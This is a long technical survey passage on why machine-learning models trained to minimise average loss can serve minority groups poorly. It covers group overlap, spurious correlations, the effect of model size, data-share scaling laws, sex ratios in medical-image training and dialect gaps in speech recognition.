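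The lemma also assumes exact minimisation over the whole population. A network that learned from a limited sample or stopped training early may be above the curve, and it may then be possible to improve it for both groups. Changing the model class is another way around the lemma. A thermostat with a dial in each room doesn't have to compromise between rooms, and a model that can tell the groups apart from their inputs may likewise not have to compromise between groups.

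## When a more flexible model removes the conflict

A flexible enough model can give a different prediction for each input, so it has to compromise only where members of both groups have the same inputs but need different answers. Using a richer model class can remove any conflict except that kind. Researchers have disagreed about whether larger networks serve small groups better in practice, partly because they trained the networks in different ways.

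### Overlap and disagreement

Suppose that data are unlimited and the model class is unrestricted, so that training can choose the prediction at each input x without affecting any other. Let m_min(x) be the average correct answer for minority members with input x, and m_maj(x) the average for majority members. Under squared loss, these are the best predictions for each group at x. Let q(x) be the chance that a person with input x belongs to the minority. If p_min(x) and p_maj(x) measure how common the input is within each group, then

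q(x) = α · p_min(x) / (α · p_min(x) + (1 − α) · p_maj(x)).

Apart from noise, a prediction f at x has an average loss of q(x)(f − m_min(x))² + (1 − q(x))(f − m_maj(x))². This is the thermostat problem with q(x) in place of α, so the best prediction is

f(x) = q(x) · m_min(x) + (1 − q(x)) · m_maj(x).

It misses the minority's right answer by 1 − q(x) times the disagreement between the groups. Squaring this and averaging over the minority's members gives

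minority's excess = average over the minority of (1 − q(x))² · (m_min(x) − m_maj(x))².

The majority's excess has q(x)² in place of (1 − q(x))² and averages over the majority's members.

A conflict therefore arises only at inputs where the groups need different answers and the input leaves some doubt about the group. Without the first condition the disagreement is zero, and without the second q(x) is 1 for every minority member, so the first factor is zero. If the inputs always reveal the group, the minority has no excess, even if it is only one in a million.

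Suppose an office building has a thermostat in each worker's room, and 10% of the workers want 24 degrees while the rest want 20. If the thermostats can't detect who is in the room, q is 0.1 everywhere and every room is set to 20.4 degrees. If each worker carries a badge that reveals their group, their room is set to 24 or 20 degrees and everyone gets the temperature they want.

Most real inputs fall between these cases. Suppose the only clue to an occupant's group is the direction of the window, and 90% of the minority but only 10% of the majority have a north-facing room. The occupant of a north-facing room is equally likely to come from either group, so the room gets 22 degrees, while south-facing rooms get about 20.05. The table gives the minority's excess as a multiple of the squared disagreement.

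| Available clue | Minority share 10% | Minority share 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Direction of the window | 0.32 | 0.86 |
| Badge | 0 | 0 |

Group size still matters for a perfectly flexible model, because a smaller group needs a clearer signal. The window removes more than half of the excess when the minority is 10% of the workers, but only about an eighth when it is 1%. The odds that a person belongs to the minority are α/(1 − α) multiplied by p_min(x)/p_maj(x). For even odds, a clue must be 9 times as common in the minority as in the majority when the minority's share is 10%, and 99 times as common when it is 1%.

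A restricted model class can create a conflict between groups even when one rule would suit them all. Suppose the right dose of a drug rises with age until 70 and then falls, and most patients are under 70. A straight line fitted to everyone mainly follows the younger patients and sets too high a dose for the oldest. Everyone of the same age needs the same dose, so a model that can fit a curve removes the problem. Extra parameters can't help, however, when two people type the same question into a chatbot and want different answers. The model could give each person the right answer only if it had more information, such as the rest of the conversation.

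### Birds on the wrong background

Much of the dispute about model size concerns *spurious correlations*, patterns that help prediction in most of the training data but have no causal connection with the right answer. In the Waterbirds data set, for example, a model must classify birds as waterbirds or landbirds. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) explains that the data set's makers cut birds out of one collection of photographs and pasted them onto forests, lakes and oceans from another. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, and the smallest group is waterbirds on land.

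Each group is a combination of bird type and background. On any given background, the correct answers for the majority and the minority are always opposite. Whether this creates a conflict depends on how clearly the bird itself shows its type.

Suppose that waterbirds and landbirds are equally common, and that the background is always obvious and matches the bird in 95% of images. The model receives the bird's shape as a single number, which averages +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. The odds that a bird on water is a waterbird are 19 to 1 before the model takes shape into account, so the classifier with the lowest average error labels it a waterbird unless its shape is below −1.47. This classifier gets 68% of landbirds on water wrong, but only 0.7% of waterbirds on water. Its average error is about 4%, whereas a classifier that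 ignored the background would have an error of 16% for every group. So even with unlimited data and no restriction on the model, minimising average error can mean relying on the background. If the shape averages were +4 and −4 instead, the best classifier would get fewer than one in a thousand birds on mismatched backgrounds wrong.

Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, describe a related problem they call feature conflict, in which two subgroups have different best classifiers. In their example, the shape averages are also +1 and −1, and the background is a noisy signal twice as strong. A classifier built for one subgroup alone could use both shape and background and reach an error of 1.3%, but any single classifier used for both subgroups has an error of at least 15.9% in one of them. Garg and colleagues state that feature conflict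 always produces such a gap. This claim is too strong, because if one subgroup is very noisy, its best classifier may still have a lower error on the other subgroup than on its own. Sharing that classifier then doesn't raise the worst error.

People can usually recognise the bird in a Waterbirds image whatever the background, so an unrestricted model trained on unlimited images would probably face little conflict. The high errors in experiments must come largely from limited data and from which of the many possible solutions training finds, and model size could matter here.

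### Why size hurt in one experiment and helped in another

Sagawa and colleagues tested the effect of model size on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The CelebA task was to recognise blonde hair, and the smallest group was blond men. They gave small groups extra weight in training so that every group counted equally. On CelebA, the narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while networks large enough to fit every training image exceeded 60%. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, while models that fitted every training image had at least 42.4%. Average error fell as model size increased on both data sets.

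Under ordinary ERM, without the extra weight, worst-group error was above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds whatever the size of the model. Increasing the model's size had removed the benefit of reweighting without making ordinary training noticeably worse.

Sagawa and colleagues explain this by how much a model must memorise. A large network can fit every training image either by using the background and memorising the few exceptions, or by using the bird and memorising the images in which the bird is hard to read. The first solution requires less memorising if the background is the clearer signal and exceptions are rare. In their simplified linear model, the squared size of the weights grows with the number of minority examples for the first solution and with the total number of examples for the second. Training finds the solution with the smallest weights that fits all the data.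 Counting minority examples more heavily in the loss doesn't change that solution, because it already classifies every example correctly.

Sagawa and colleagues proved a theorem for an extreme case, in which the minority supplies at most one example in 2,001 and the spurious signal is very clear. A large enough model then has a worst-group error of at least two thirds, while a small reweighted model with unlimited data stays below one quarter. In simulations with 3,000 examples, 10% of them from the minority, worst-group error was 28.5% for the best small model and about 55% for very large ones. The largest models did best when the researchers made the groups equal in size or removed the spurious signal, so their evidence that larger models do worse is limited to data with both imbalanced groups and a spurious signal.

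*The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) varied the depth and width of several image networks and of BERT, a language model, all trained with plain ERM. Larger models either helped the worst group or did no harm. Replacing an 18-layer pretrained network with a 152-layer one cut the worst-group error on Waterbirds by about 18%. Larger pretrained models also did better on MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another and words such as "never" are a misleading sign of contradiction. Size made little difference on CelebA or for networks trained from scratch.

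The two papers also enlarged their models in different ways. For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues kept a pretrained network fixed and added random combinations of its outputs, which supplied no new information about the bird. When Pham and colleagues repeated that set-up with ERM, worst-group error stayed near 50% once there were more than 1,000 combinations. The improvements Pham and colleagues found came from larger networks pretrained on other images, and such networks may represent the bird better. They left the role of pretraining to later work.

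Even the favourable results were modest. When Pham and colleagues compared ERM with a method designed for the worst group, ERM's worst-group accuracy was only 39% on Waterbirds, 58% on the hair task and 68% on MultiNLI.

### When the inputs give no clue

In *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022) studied the effect of model size when the data contain no shortcut. Both groups have the same distribution of inputs, so the inputs carry no information about the group, but each group has its own linear rule linking inputs to answers. The researchers call this the worst case, because a large model could otherwise learn to separate the groups.

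Maity and colleagues' main model passes the inputs through a fixed layer of random nonlinear units, and training sets only the weight on each unit's output. Adding units makes the model larger without changing the problem. They derive an exact formula for the minority's error when the numbers of examples, inputs and units all grow in proportion. Once the model was large enough to fit every training example, further growth lowered the minority's error or left it unchanged. They saw this trend in plots covering a range of minority shares and of angles between the two rules, but did not prove it for every setting.

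The result was different for ordinary linear regression. A linear model can gain parameters only by gaining inputs, so the problem grows with the model. When there are more inputs than examples, many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly, and the method chooses the smallest, which misses part of the true rule. If the data have little noise and both groups follow the same rule, adding inputs raises the minority's error.

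The minority's error can fall while the conflict remains. Suppose the two rules are exact opposites, each with a strength of 1, and the minority's share is 20%. With unlimited data, the minority's excess under the best average model is 0.8² × 4 = 2.56, where 4 is the average squared disagreement between the rules. A model that predicted zero for everyone would have an excess of 1. According to Maity and colleagues' formulas for linear regression, predictions shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows far beyond the number of examples. The minority's error then falls because the model has learned less of the majority's rule.

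In their classification experiments, increasing model size helped the minority when the angle between the two rules was acute and harmed it when the angle was obtuse. They suggest that part of the difference from regression arises because signal and noise are hard to adjust separately in classification, but they leave the question open. Their regression result therefore only weakly supports the general claim that larger classifiers help minorities.

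### Gaps without disagreement or imbalance

The overlap formula assumes unlimited data. With limited data, a gap can appear even if both groups follow the same rule. In *Bias-inducing geometries*, Sarao Mannelli, Gerace and colleagues (2022) model two groups as overlapping clouds of points, each with its own linear labelling rule. They can vary the groups' sizes, the spread of each cloud, the similarity of the rules and the amount of data separately, then calculate how accurate a single linear classifier will be for each group. The calculation uses a method from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, but its predictions matched their simulations.

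When the rules were identical, one classifier could have served both groups perfectly, but the smaller group's accuracy could still be less than 80% of the larger group's. This happened when the cloud a point belonged to helped predict its label, and the effect was stronger when data were scarce. Balancing the groups did not guarantee equal accuracy. A group with widely scattered inputs needs more examples than a compact one, so a compact group could have the higher accuracy even with 10% of the data.

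Sharing a model can also help the smaller group. When the two rules were similar and there was enough data to avoid severe overfitting, the smaller group did better with a shared model than with a separate one. The larger group also gained at intermediate amounts of data, but this gain disappeared with very large data sets because the group then had enough examples of its own.

Subramonian and colleagues add model size to this kind of theory. They study linear regression in which the inputs pass through a random linear layer, whose width sets the number of parameters. In one set of calculations, the groups were equal in size and there were no spurious correlations, but the groups differed in their true coefficients and the scale of their inputs. Pooling could still amplify the gap, as it did in some of Bell and Sagun's experiments. When there were more inputs than examples, large models consistently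 amplified it. The effect was especially strong when the two numbers were nearly equal. With three quarters as many inputs as examples, large models generally amplified the gap and small ones reduced it. Strong regularisation, a penalty on large weights, brought the amplification factor close to 1 at any model size.

They also gave the minority extra inputs that did not vary in the majority. In some settings, the minority's error levelled off above the majority's as the number of parameters grew. But every layer in their model is linear, so the model cannot fit a curve or learn a separate rule for one region. Once the random layer is at least as wide as the input, widening it further does not let the model represent any new functions. The theory therefore describes how the number of parameters affects learning from limited data, not the effect of a richer model class.

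More recent theory helps explain why shortcuts survive in large models. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) splits each input into a core part that determines the answer and a spurious part that accompanies it, such as a boat and the blue water behind it. Ordinary linear regression with enough data and no regularisation does not rely on the spurious part on average. Regularisation can lower the test error but makes the model use the spurious part. Under the paper's conditions, the regularisation strength that gives the lowest test error lies in a range where stronger regularisation would increase this reliance.

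Bombari and Mondelli then prove that a very large model with random nonlinear units makes nearly the same predictions as a regularised linear regression, even if the developer applies no penalty. The size of this hidden penalty depends on the type of unit and on the ratio of inputs to examples. With no explicit penalty, adding data reduces the hidden one, but adding units does not. If trained networks behave similarly, a larger data set should weaken shortcuts more reliably than a larger model.

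### Large pretrained models

Evidence from 2025 and 2026, mostly on models that process both images and text, does not suggest that size alone removes shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models on 124 misleading patterns in questions about real images. Even the strongest models of the time often relied on these patterns. Further training on synthetic examples helped with patterns the models had not seen before but lowered overall performance.

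*On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 models from four families on 29,386 questions each. It found 375 cases in which the larger of two models from the same family did worse on a category of questions, counting each pair and category separately. Thirteen categories showed this reversal in more than one family, which makes accidents of a single training run a less likely explanation. Because the study grouped questions rather than people, it shows that averages can hide losses but not that small groups of people bear them.

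Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) ran a closer test in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*. They examined 194 public models that classify an image by matching it with short descriptions. One of their tests, UrbanCars, uses images of city cars and country vehicles on city or country backgrounds, beside a second object such as a traffic light or a cow. In the hardest images, both the background and the second object point to the wrong answer.

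Larger models were usually more accurate on ImageNet, a general test of object recognition (rank correlation 0.68), but size had almost no correlation with worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars (0.05). Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85% had worst-group accuracies of 31%, 74% and 86%.

Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. Scaling up improved ImageNet accuracy in 25 of 26 comparisons, by 2.6 points on average. Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars fell by 4.2 points on average, but it rose in 12 comparisons and fell in 13. Results varied widely between models, so this is better evidence that size has no dependable effect on worst-group accuracy than that it does harm. The largest model had 3.6 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

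Model size had a correlation of 0.52 with accuracy on images where both clues agreed with the car, but only 0.16 where both contradicted it. The amount of training data had almost the same correlation in the two cases, 0.53 and 0.54. This fits Bombari and Mondelli's theory, although public models with more training data also differ in other ways.

The quality of the data seemed to matter too. Models trained on one carefully filtered set of about two billion images averaged a worst-group accuracy of 79% on UrbanCars, against 54% for models trained on an unfiltered set of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole difference to filtering, but these averages cover models of different designs. In smaller comparisons that held the design fixed, models trained on larger and better-filtered sets still tended to do better. Sarridis and colleagues did not measure how often the misleading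 combinations occur in each set, so some of the improvement may come from a larger share of images with those combinations.

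## Does a group's error fall as its share of the training data rises?

When training exactly minimises the aggregate risk, raising a group's share never raises that group's risk, though it may not lower it. Developers train on a limited number of examples, so a group's share determines both its weight in the average and how many of its examples the model can learn from. Experiments that vary the share have found large effects for some groups and none for others.

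### Weight and number of examples

A developer can change a group's weight without collecting more data by multiplying the loss on each of its examples by a constant. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of the population but only 1% of a training set of 10,000. If each minority loss is multiplied by 10 and each majority loss by about 0.91, the weighted average equals the population's average loss in expectation. But the minority's average loss is still estimated from only 100 examples. If losses vary equally within both groups, the variance of the weighted average is 82% higher than it would be if 1,000 of the 10,000 examples came from the minority. If the developer instead gives both groups equal total weight, the variance is about 25 times that of a sample of the same size split evenly between them.

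Rolf and colleagues prove that, for a given set of intended group weights, a sample estimates a fixed model's risk with the lowest variance when the number of examples from each group is proportional to the group's intended weight times the standard deviation of its losses. A group whose losses vary widely therefore needs more examples than its weight alone would suggest. The proof covers only the precision of this estimate, which is just part of what makes a trained model good.

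Most experiments on group shares keep the total number of examples fixed and minimise an ordinary average loss. Raising a group's share then gives it both more examples and more weight in the average, so any fall in its error could come from either.

### A scaling law for group risk

Rolf and colleagues propose a formula for how a group's risk depends on the amount of data:

R_g ≈ σ_g² · n_g^(−p) + τ_g² · n^(−q) + δ_g

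n_g is the number of training examples from the group, and n is the total number. The first term is error that only the group's own examples can reduce, such as a speech recogniser's mistakes on vowels peculiar to one accent. The second is error that anyone's examples can reduce, such as mistakes about which words tend to follow each other. The constants σ_g² and τ_g² set the sizes of these terms, and the exponents p and q set how quickly they shrink. The last term, δ_g, is the error that remains however much data there is.

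If each group has its own model, other groups' data can't help and τ_g is zero. If group membership is irrelevant to the task and the model class allows for that, σ_g is zero and only the total sample size matters. Rolf and colleagues also work out an intermediate case, a linear regression in which two groups share every coefficient except the intercept. The extra error from estimating a group's intercept is proportional to 1/n_g, while the error from estimating the shared coefficients depends on n.

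Suppose there are 10,000 training examples, with σ² = 2, τ² = 5, both exponents equal to 0.5 and δ = 0.05. The shared term is then 0.05 at every minority share. The last column of the table shows the minority's risk if σ² were 0.02 instead, meaning the model had little to learn that was specific to the group.

| Minority share | Minority examples | Own-group term | Minority risk | Minority risk if σ² = 0.02 |
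|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 0.028 | 0.128 | 0.100 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.063 | 0.163 | 0.101 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.102 |

Cutting the minority's share from 50% to 1% more than doubles its risk when σ² = 2, but makes almost no difference when σ² = 0.02. A group also benefits less from extra data when it already has a lot. If σ² = 2 and the majority has the same constants as the minority, moving from a 1% minority share to equal shares raises the majority's risk from 0.120 to 0.128 and lowers the minority's from 0.300 to 0.128. A small share of a huge data set may also be enough. With a million examples and a minority share of 1%, the minority's risk is 0.075, lower than with half of 10,000 examples.

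The formula leaves out conflict between groups. As the data grow at a fixed share, the first two terms vanish and the risk approaches δ_g, which doesn't depend on the share. But in the thermostat problem, the minority's excess persists no matter how many people the developer surveys. The scaling law therefore suits cases where the model is flexible enough to serve both groups and the shortfall comes from scarce data.

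### The best allocation for the average

Suppose a developer can afford a fixed number of examples and cares only about the aggregate risk. Moving an example from the majority to the minority lowers the average as long as the minority's next example is worth more, after allowing for the group's size. At the best allocation, the next example is worth the same in every group. If γ_g is group g's share of the population, its best share of the training data is proportional to

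(γ_g · σ_g²)^(1/(p + 1)).

Because p is positive, the exponent is below 1, which reduces the differences between large and small groups. With equal σ and p = 0.5, a minority that makes up 10% of the population should supply about 19% of the data, and one that makes up 1% should supply about 4.5%. With p = 1, the figures are 25% and 9%. Under these conditions, even a developer with no interest in fairness should over-represent the minority.

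The aggregate risk falls only slightly, however. With the constants from the table and a minority that is 10% of the population, raising the minority's share of the training data from 10% to 19% lowers the aggregate risk by 0.0007 and the minority's risk by 0.017.

The result requires all groups to have the same exponent p. With equal σ, it holds for any group whose population share is no more than one divided by the number of groups. With two groups, it also holds if the minority's σ is larger than the majority's, but it can fail if the minority's σ is smaller. For example, if a minority makes up 10% of the population and its σ² is a tenth of the majority's, its best share of the training data is only about 4.7% when p = 0.5. If σ is zero for every group, all allocations are equally good.

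### Fitting the law to data

Rolf and colleagues varied group shares in five data sets. They kept the training size fixed for each data set and ran ten trials per mix. In one data set, a network classified pictures by whether they showed something that moves by air or on land, and the groups were animals and vehicles. The other four covered skin lesions in patients above and below 55, ratings in reviews of history and fantasy books, certificates in online courses for students with more or less education, and the incomes of men and women.

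In the picture task, the average loss rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training set. In the skin lesion task, it rose sharply when older patients supplied less than 20%. Outside these ranges, the average stayed fairly flat, even where individual groups' losses changed considerably.

The fitted exponents varied widely. A tenfold cut in a group's own examples would nearly triple the own-group term for animals (p = 0.47) but raise it by only 4% for women in the income data (p = 0.018). Exponents also differed between groups in the same data set, although the best-allocation formula assumes they are the same. In another comparison, adding the group as an input made a group's loss rise more steeply when its share was small. This input can remove a conflict between groups, but the model then has to learn the small group's own rule from few examples.

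The fits were too unstable to determine exact shares. In one test, Rolf and colleagues fitted the law using a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews from each genre, then used it to choose the mix for a new training set that would minimise the higher of the two groups' losses. On average, that loss was lower than with equal shares or population shares, and the average loss was no higher. But for a new set of 40,000 reviews, the recommended share of history books ranged from 0.002% to 82% across ten pilots, while a direct search put the best share at 7%.

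The law also assumes that adding data never hurts, whichever group it comes from. In the skin image data, one study supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and all 7,401 showed benign lesions. Leaving out that study's images raised the AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random malignant case above a random benign one) on the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905.

### Sex ratios in medical images

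Medical images provide some of the most direct tests, because researchers can change the ratio of men to women while keeping the number of images fixed. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained networks to recognise 14 diseases in chest X-rays, with women supplying 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images. Their main collection came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and each training set drawn from it had 48,568 images, with equal numbers of cases of each disease for men and women.

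Over 20 random splits, the average AUC across diseases was significantly lower for a sex when it supplied 25% of the training images than when it supplied half. Raising its share from half to all of the images made no significant difference. This doesn't prove that there is no difference, but the pattern fits the diminishing returns in the scaling law. Networks trained on one sex also did worse on the other in a second collection, CheXpert, and with two other network designs.

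Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, used the same two collections, with training sets that were 0%, 50% or 100% women and ten splits. Some NIH patients had as many as 184 images, so the researchers kept one per patient, preferring images labelled with a disease because many of the "no finding" labels appear to be wrong. In the NIH images, the networks detected pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) better in men than in women whatever the training mix, even when every training image came from a woman. In the CheXpert images, they detected it better in women.

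Weng and colleagues conclude that the mix of men and women in the training data affects performance, strongly for some diseases, but cannot fully explain the gaps between men and women. Larrazabal and colleagues compare the same sex under different training mixes, while Weng and colleagues mainly compare men with women under the same mix. Adding images of women to the training data can lower women's error and still leave it above men's.

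Breast tissue was one suspected cause of the remaining gap. It can obscure part of the lungs, which makes X-rays harder for human radiologists to read too, as *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) explains. But the gap remained when Weng and colleagues cropped out the lower two fifths of every image. They also tested each pneumothorax model on the image collection it had not been trained on. Large gaps appeared only in tests on NIH images, whichever collection the model was trained on, so the cause probably lies in those images or their labels.

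*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) identifies chest drains, which doctors use to treat pneumothorax, as one possible factor. Models did worse on patients who had the condition but no drain, and on patients who had a drain but not the condition. If drains are more common among one sex's positive cases, this can create a performance gap between the sexes that changing the sex ratio in the training data will not remove.

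Anatomy or image quality may still matter in other tasks. In *Unsupervised bias discovery in medical image segmentation* (2023), models that outline the lungs and heart in X-rays tended to do better on women, whether they were trained only on men or only on women.

Being a small share of the training data can hurt one group more than another. Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, compared seven sex ratios, using about 3,500 training images each time and testing on balanced sets. The ordinary model did substantially worse on women than on men when women made up 5% of the training data, but about equally well on both sexes when men made up 5%.

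Age followed a different pattern. Raumanns and colleagues raised the share of patients aged 50 or under from 5% to 35% and lowered the share of those over 80 by the same amount, yet the youngest group had the best results under every mix. This comparison is less clean because the mix weighted towards older patients had 2,348 training images, while the one weighted towards younger patients had 4,740. Raumanns and colleagues used five random splits per mix, ran no significance tests, and describe the work as exploratory.

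Balancing a small data set can lower accuracy. In *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction*, training on equal numbers of men and women lowered accuracy on heart failure from 84% to 76%, mostly because results for men got worse. The study suggests that signs of disease in the heart failure data may conflict between the sexes, so that training on both together harms the model. For coronary artery disease, balancing raised accuracy for women from 85% to 90%.

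### Separation inside the model

Comparing many groups within the same data set can help explain why a group's share matters more in some cases than in others. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) made such comparisons using handwritten digits in two colours, chest X-rays, skin lesions and online comments that might be toxic. They first trained a model on a random sample of each data set. For each attribute, such as sex or the angle of an X-ray, they then trained the model further on 11 sets of equal size, in which one group's share ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. In the main experiments, this further training changed only the network's last layer, and they repeated it nine times for each mix.

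Alloula and colleagues measure sensitivity as the slope of a group's accuracy against its share of the training data, averaged over the two groups. A slope of 0.10 means accuracy rises by about ten percentage points as the share goes from 0 to 100%. They report slopes from 0 to 0.14 for the three real-world data sets. In their detailed results, the highest slope is 0.129 when further training changes the whole network and 0.020 when it changes only the last layer.

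| Data set | Attribute that defines the groups | Slope, whole network | Slope, last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Source of the images | 0.129 | 0.020 |
| Skin lesions | Sex | 0.058 | 0.004 |
| Skin lesions | Random split | −0.010 | −0.001 |
| Comments | Mention of sexual orientation | 0.094 | 0.000 |
| Comments | Random split | 0.008 | −0.001 |
| Chest X-rays | Angle of view | 0.034 | 0.001 |
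| Chest X-rays | Age | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| Chest X-rays | Sex | 0.004 | 0.001 |

Randomly split groups don't really differ, so their slopes give a rough estimate of the noise. In the skin and comment data, a slope of about 0.01 may be due to chance.

Alloula and colleagues tested three common explanations for a group's high sensitivity: that the group was rare in the original training data, that the model initially did badly on it, or that its positive and negative labels were imbalanced. None of these factors correlated significantly with sensitivity in every data set. Initial accuracy did in the X-rays (0.52) and the comments (0.93), and label imbalance did in the comments (−0.95). Rarity was not significant in any data set, although it came close in the comments (p = 0.053).

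They propose the *latent separation hypothesis* instead. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, its representation, and the last layer computes the answer from that list. According to the hypothesis, a group's share of the training data matters to the extent that the two groups' representations differ. If X-rays of men and women with the same disease status have similar representations, what the last layer learns from one sex carries over to the other.

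In the digit experiment, the task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and the groups were either red and green digits or low and high digits. Under both groupings, the two groups were equal in size, initial accuracy and label balance. The representations of low and high digits were about twice as far apart as those of red and green digits. Accuracy on low or high digits dropped sharply when that group was left out of further training, while leaving out a colour made little difference.

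Alloula and colleagues also prove a theorem, which measures separation by *total variation distance*. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, so it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for ones that never overlap. Suppose that among cases with the same correct label, the distance between the two groups' representations is at most ε. Then for any two last layers trained on different mixes,

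change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy.

Accuracy here is the average of the accuracies on positive and negative cases. For each label, a last layer is correct on some set of representations. The chance that a group member with that label falls in that set differs by at most ε from the chance for everyone with that label. Comparing two last layers involves two such differences, so the change in a group's accuracy differs from the change in overall accuracy by at most 2ε. If ε is 0.05 and a change in the training mix changes overall accuracy by 0.002, either group's accuracy can change by at most 0.102.

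The theorem sets only an upper limit on how much a group's error depends on its share of the training data. This limit is low when groups have similar representations, but groups with different representations may also be insensitive to their shares. The same boundary can classify two groups correctly even if they occupy separate regions, in which case training on either would serve both.

The way Alloula and colleagues estimate separation weakens the link between the theorem and the experiments. They measure the distance separately for each number in the representation and take the average. The distance between full representations is at least as large as the distance for any single number, so the average can understate it, and the limits calculated from the average are not guaranteed to hold. Small samples, however, inflate the estimates. In the skin data, with 1,000 test images, even random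 groups had an estimated distance above 0.25.

The evidence for the wider hypothesis is therefore mainly correlational. Greater separation correlated with greater sensitivity in all three real-world data sets, including when Alloula and colleagues trained the whole network or started from scratch (correlations from 0.33 to 0.93). However, each correlation rests on only about five to eleven attributes. The hypothesis was also useful for predicting results in two large X-ray models, each pretrained on more than a million images. Separation was greatest for imaging attributes such as the angle of view, and balancing those attributes raised accuracy by two to three points, whereas balancing sex or race had little effect.

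One experiment tried to test causation by penalising separation during the first stage of training. Measured separation fell from 0.995 to 0.87, and the average accuracy slope fell from 0.010 to zero. The theorem cannot explain this result, because it still allows any change when ε is 0.87. Overall accuracy also dropped from 79% to 74%, and a model that has lost useful information may be less sensitive to the training mix for that reason alone.

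### When a small share predicts a large error

A group's share of the training data matters most when it is close to zero. Alloula and colleagues found that loss changed about twice as steeply with share in the outermost tenths of the range (0–10% and 90–100%) as over the whole range. Loss was also slightly more sensitive to share when they used fewer X-rays in total. Both findings fit the scaling law, in which the first few hundred examples from a group help far more than later ones.

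Giving each group an equal share of the training data is not always best. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) study four groups formed by a label and one other attribute, such as a bird's type and its background. Their theory assumes that training finds the best linear classifier for each mix, so a group's share matters only because it sets the group's weight in the average loss. In one calculation, equal shares gave an average accuracy of 0.921 across the four groups, and a tenth of all the mixes they tried exceeded 0.918. When they trained networks on 343 mixes for each of four data sets, many unequal mixes again matched equal shares, and some did better. An average over groups can hide a poor result for one of them, but the finding shows that a group with less than an equal share isn't necessarily neglected.

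Pan and colleagues also found that moving towards equal shares was not always the fastest way to improve. They chose three starting mixes for which their theory recommended a different direction, and that direction raised accuracy faster in all four data sets.

A small share is thus a good reason to expect a large error if the group has few examples in absolute terms and the model needs to learn something from them that it cannot learn from the majority's. If the model is too rigid to fit both groups, a small share is a warning even when the group has plenty of examples. A small share is only weak evidence of a large error if the group's cases resemble everyone else's. A large share does not guarantee a low error either. If the images are harder to read, the labels are wrong or the model relies on a clue such as a chest drain, a group can supply all of the training data and still have a higher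 error than a group that supplied none, as women did in the NIH pneumothorax images.

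## Measured gaps in speech, face and language systems

In experiments on group shares, researchers choose what goes into the training set. Auditors of commercial systems seldom have that control, and developers rarely publish how many hours of speech or how many photographs each group supplied. Auditors can measure the risk gap between two groups of users, but it is hard for them to separate the effect of a small share from the effects of poor recordings, wrong labels or a decision threshold that suits other people better.

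### Accents and dialects

Koenecke and colleagues published the best-known audit of speech recognisers in 2020. They ran interviews with 42 white and 73 Black speakers through systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft (Digital Watch, *Speech recognition systems present racial disparities, study finds*). The *word error rate*, which counts wrong, missing and extra words, averaged 0.19 for white speakers and 0.35 for Black speakers.

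The gap was wider for the worst transcripts than these averages suggest. Koenecke and colleagues also counted the samples, about 15 seconds long on average, in which a system got at least half the words wrong. According to Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers*, this happened in over 20% of the samples from Black speakers and fewer than 2% of those from white speakers. Transcripts this poor are nearly useless, and they were more than ten times as common for Black speakers, whose average error rate was less than twice that of white speakers.

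Age and gender don't explain the gap, because the audit's two groups of speakers were similar in both. The gap was just as large when the groups spoke identical phrases, so Koenecke and colleagues traced it to the acoustic model, which links sounds to words, rather than the language model, which estimates which words are likely to come next. Identical phrases don't rule out a difference in recording quality, because a noisy room makes any phrase harder to recognise. But the gap was larger for speakers who used more African American Vernacular English, which points to dialect unless those speakers also had the worst recordings. Koenecke and colleagues recommended more diverse training data, though they had not measured how the five systems' training data affected the gap.

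*Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025) found that words were more likely to be misrecognised when they were pronounced with features of the dialect, such as "test" without its last consonant or "workin'" for "working". Unlike several earlier studies, it found no significant difference between men and women. Adding a language model still improved recognition, so better acoustic data may not be the only remedy.

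*This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) reviews comparisons of further dialects and, citing earlier work, attributes the gaps mainly to imbalanced training data. In one comparison from the Pacific Northwest, error rates were lowest for white speakers, then rose for speakers of African American English, Yakama English and Chicano English, in that order. Group size alone is unlikely to explain this order, because far more people speak Chicano English than Yakama English, the variety of a single Native American nation, yet Chicano English had the higher error rate. The gaps probably also depend on how much a dialect differs from the speech that dominates the training data, and may depend on differences between the recordings.

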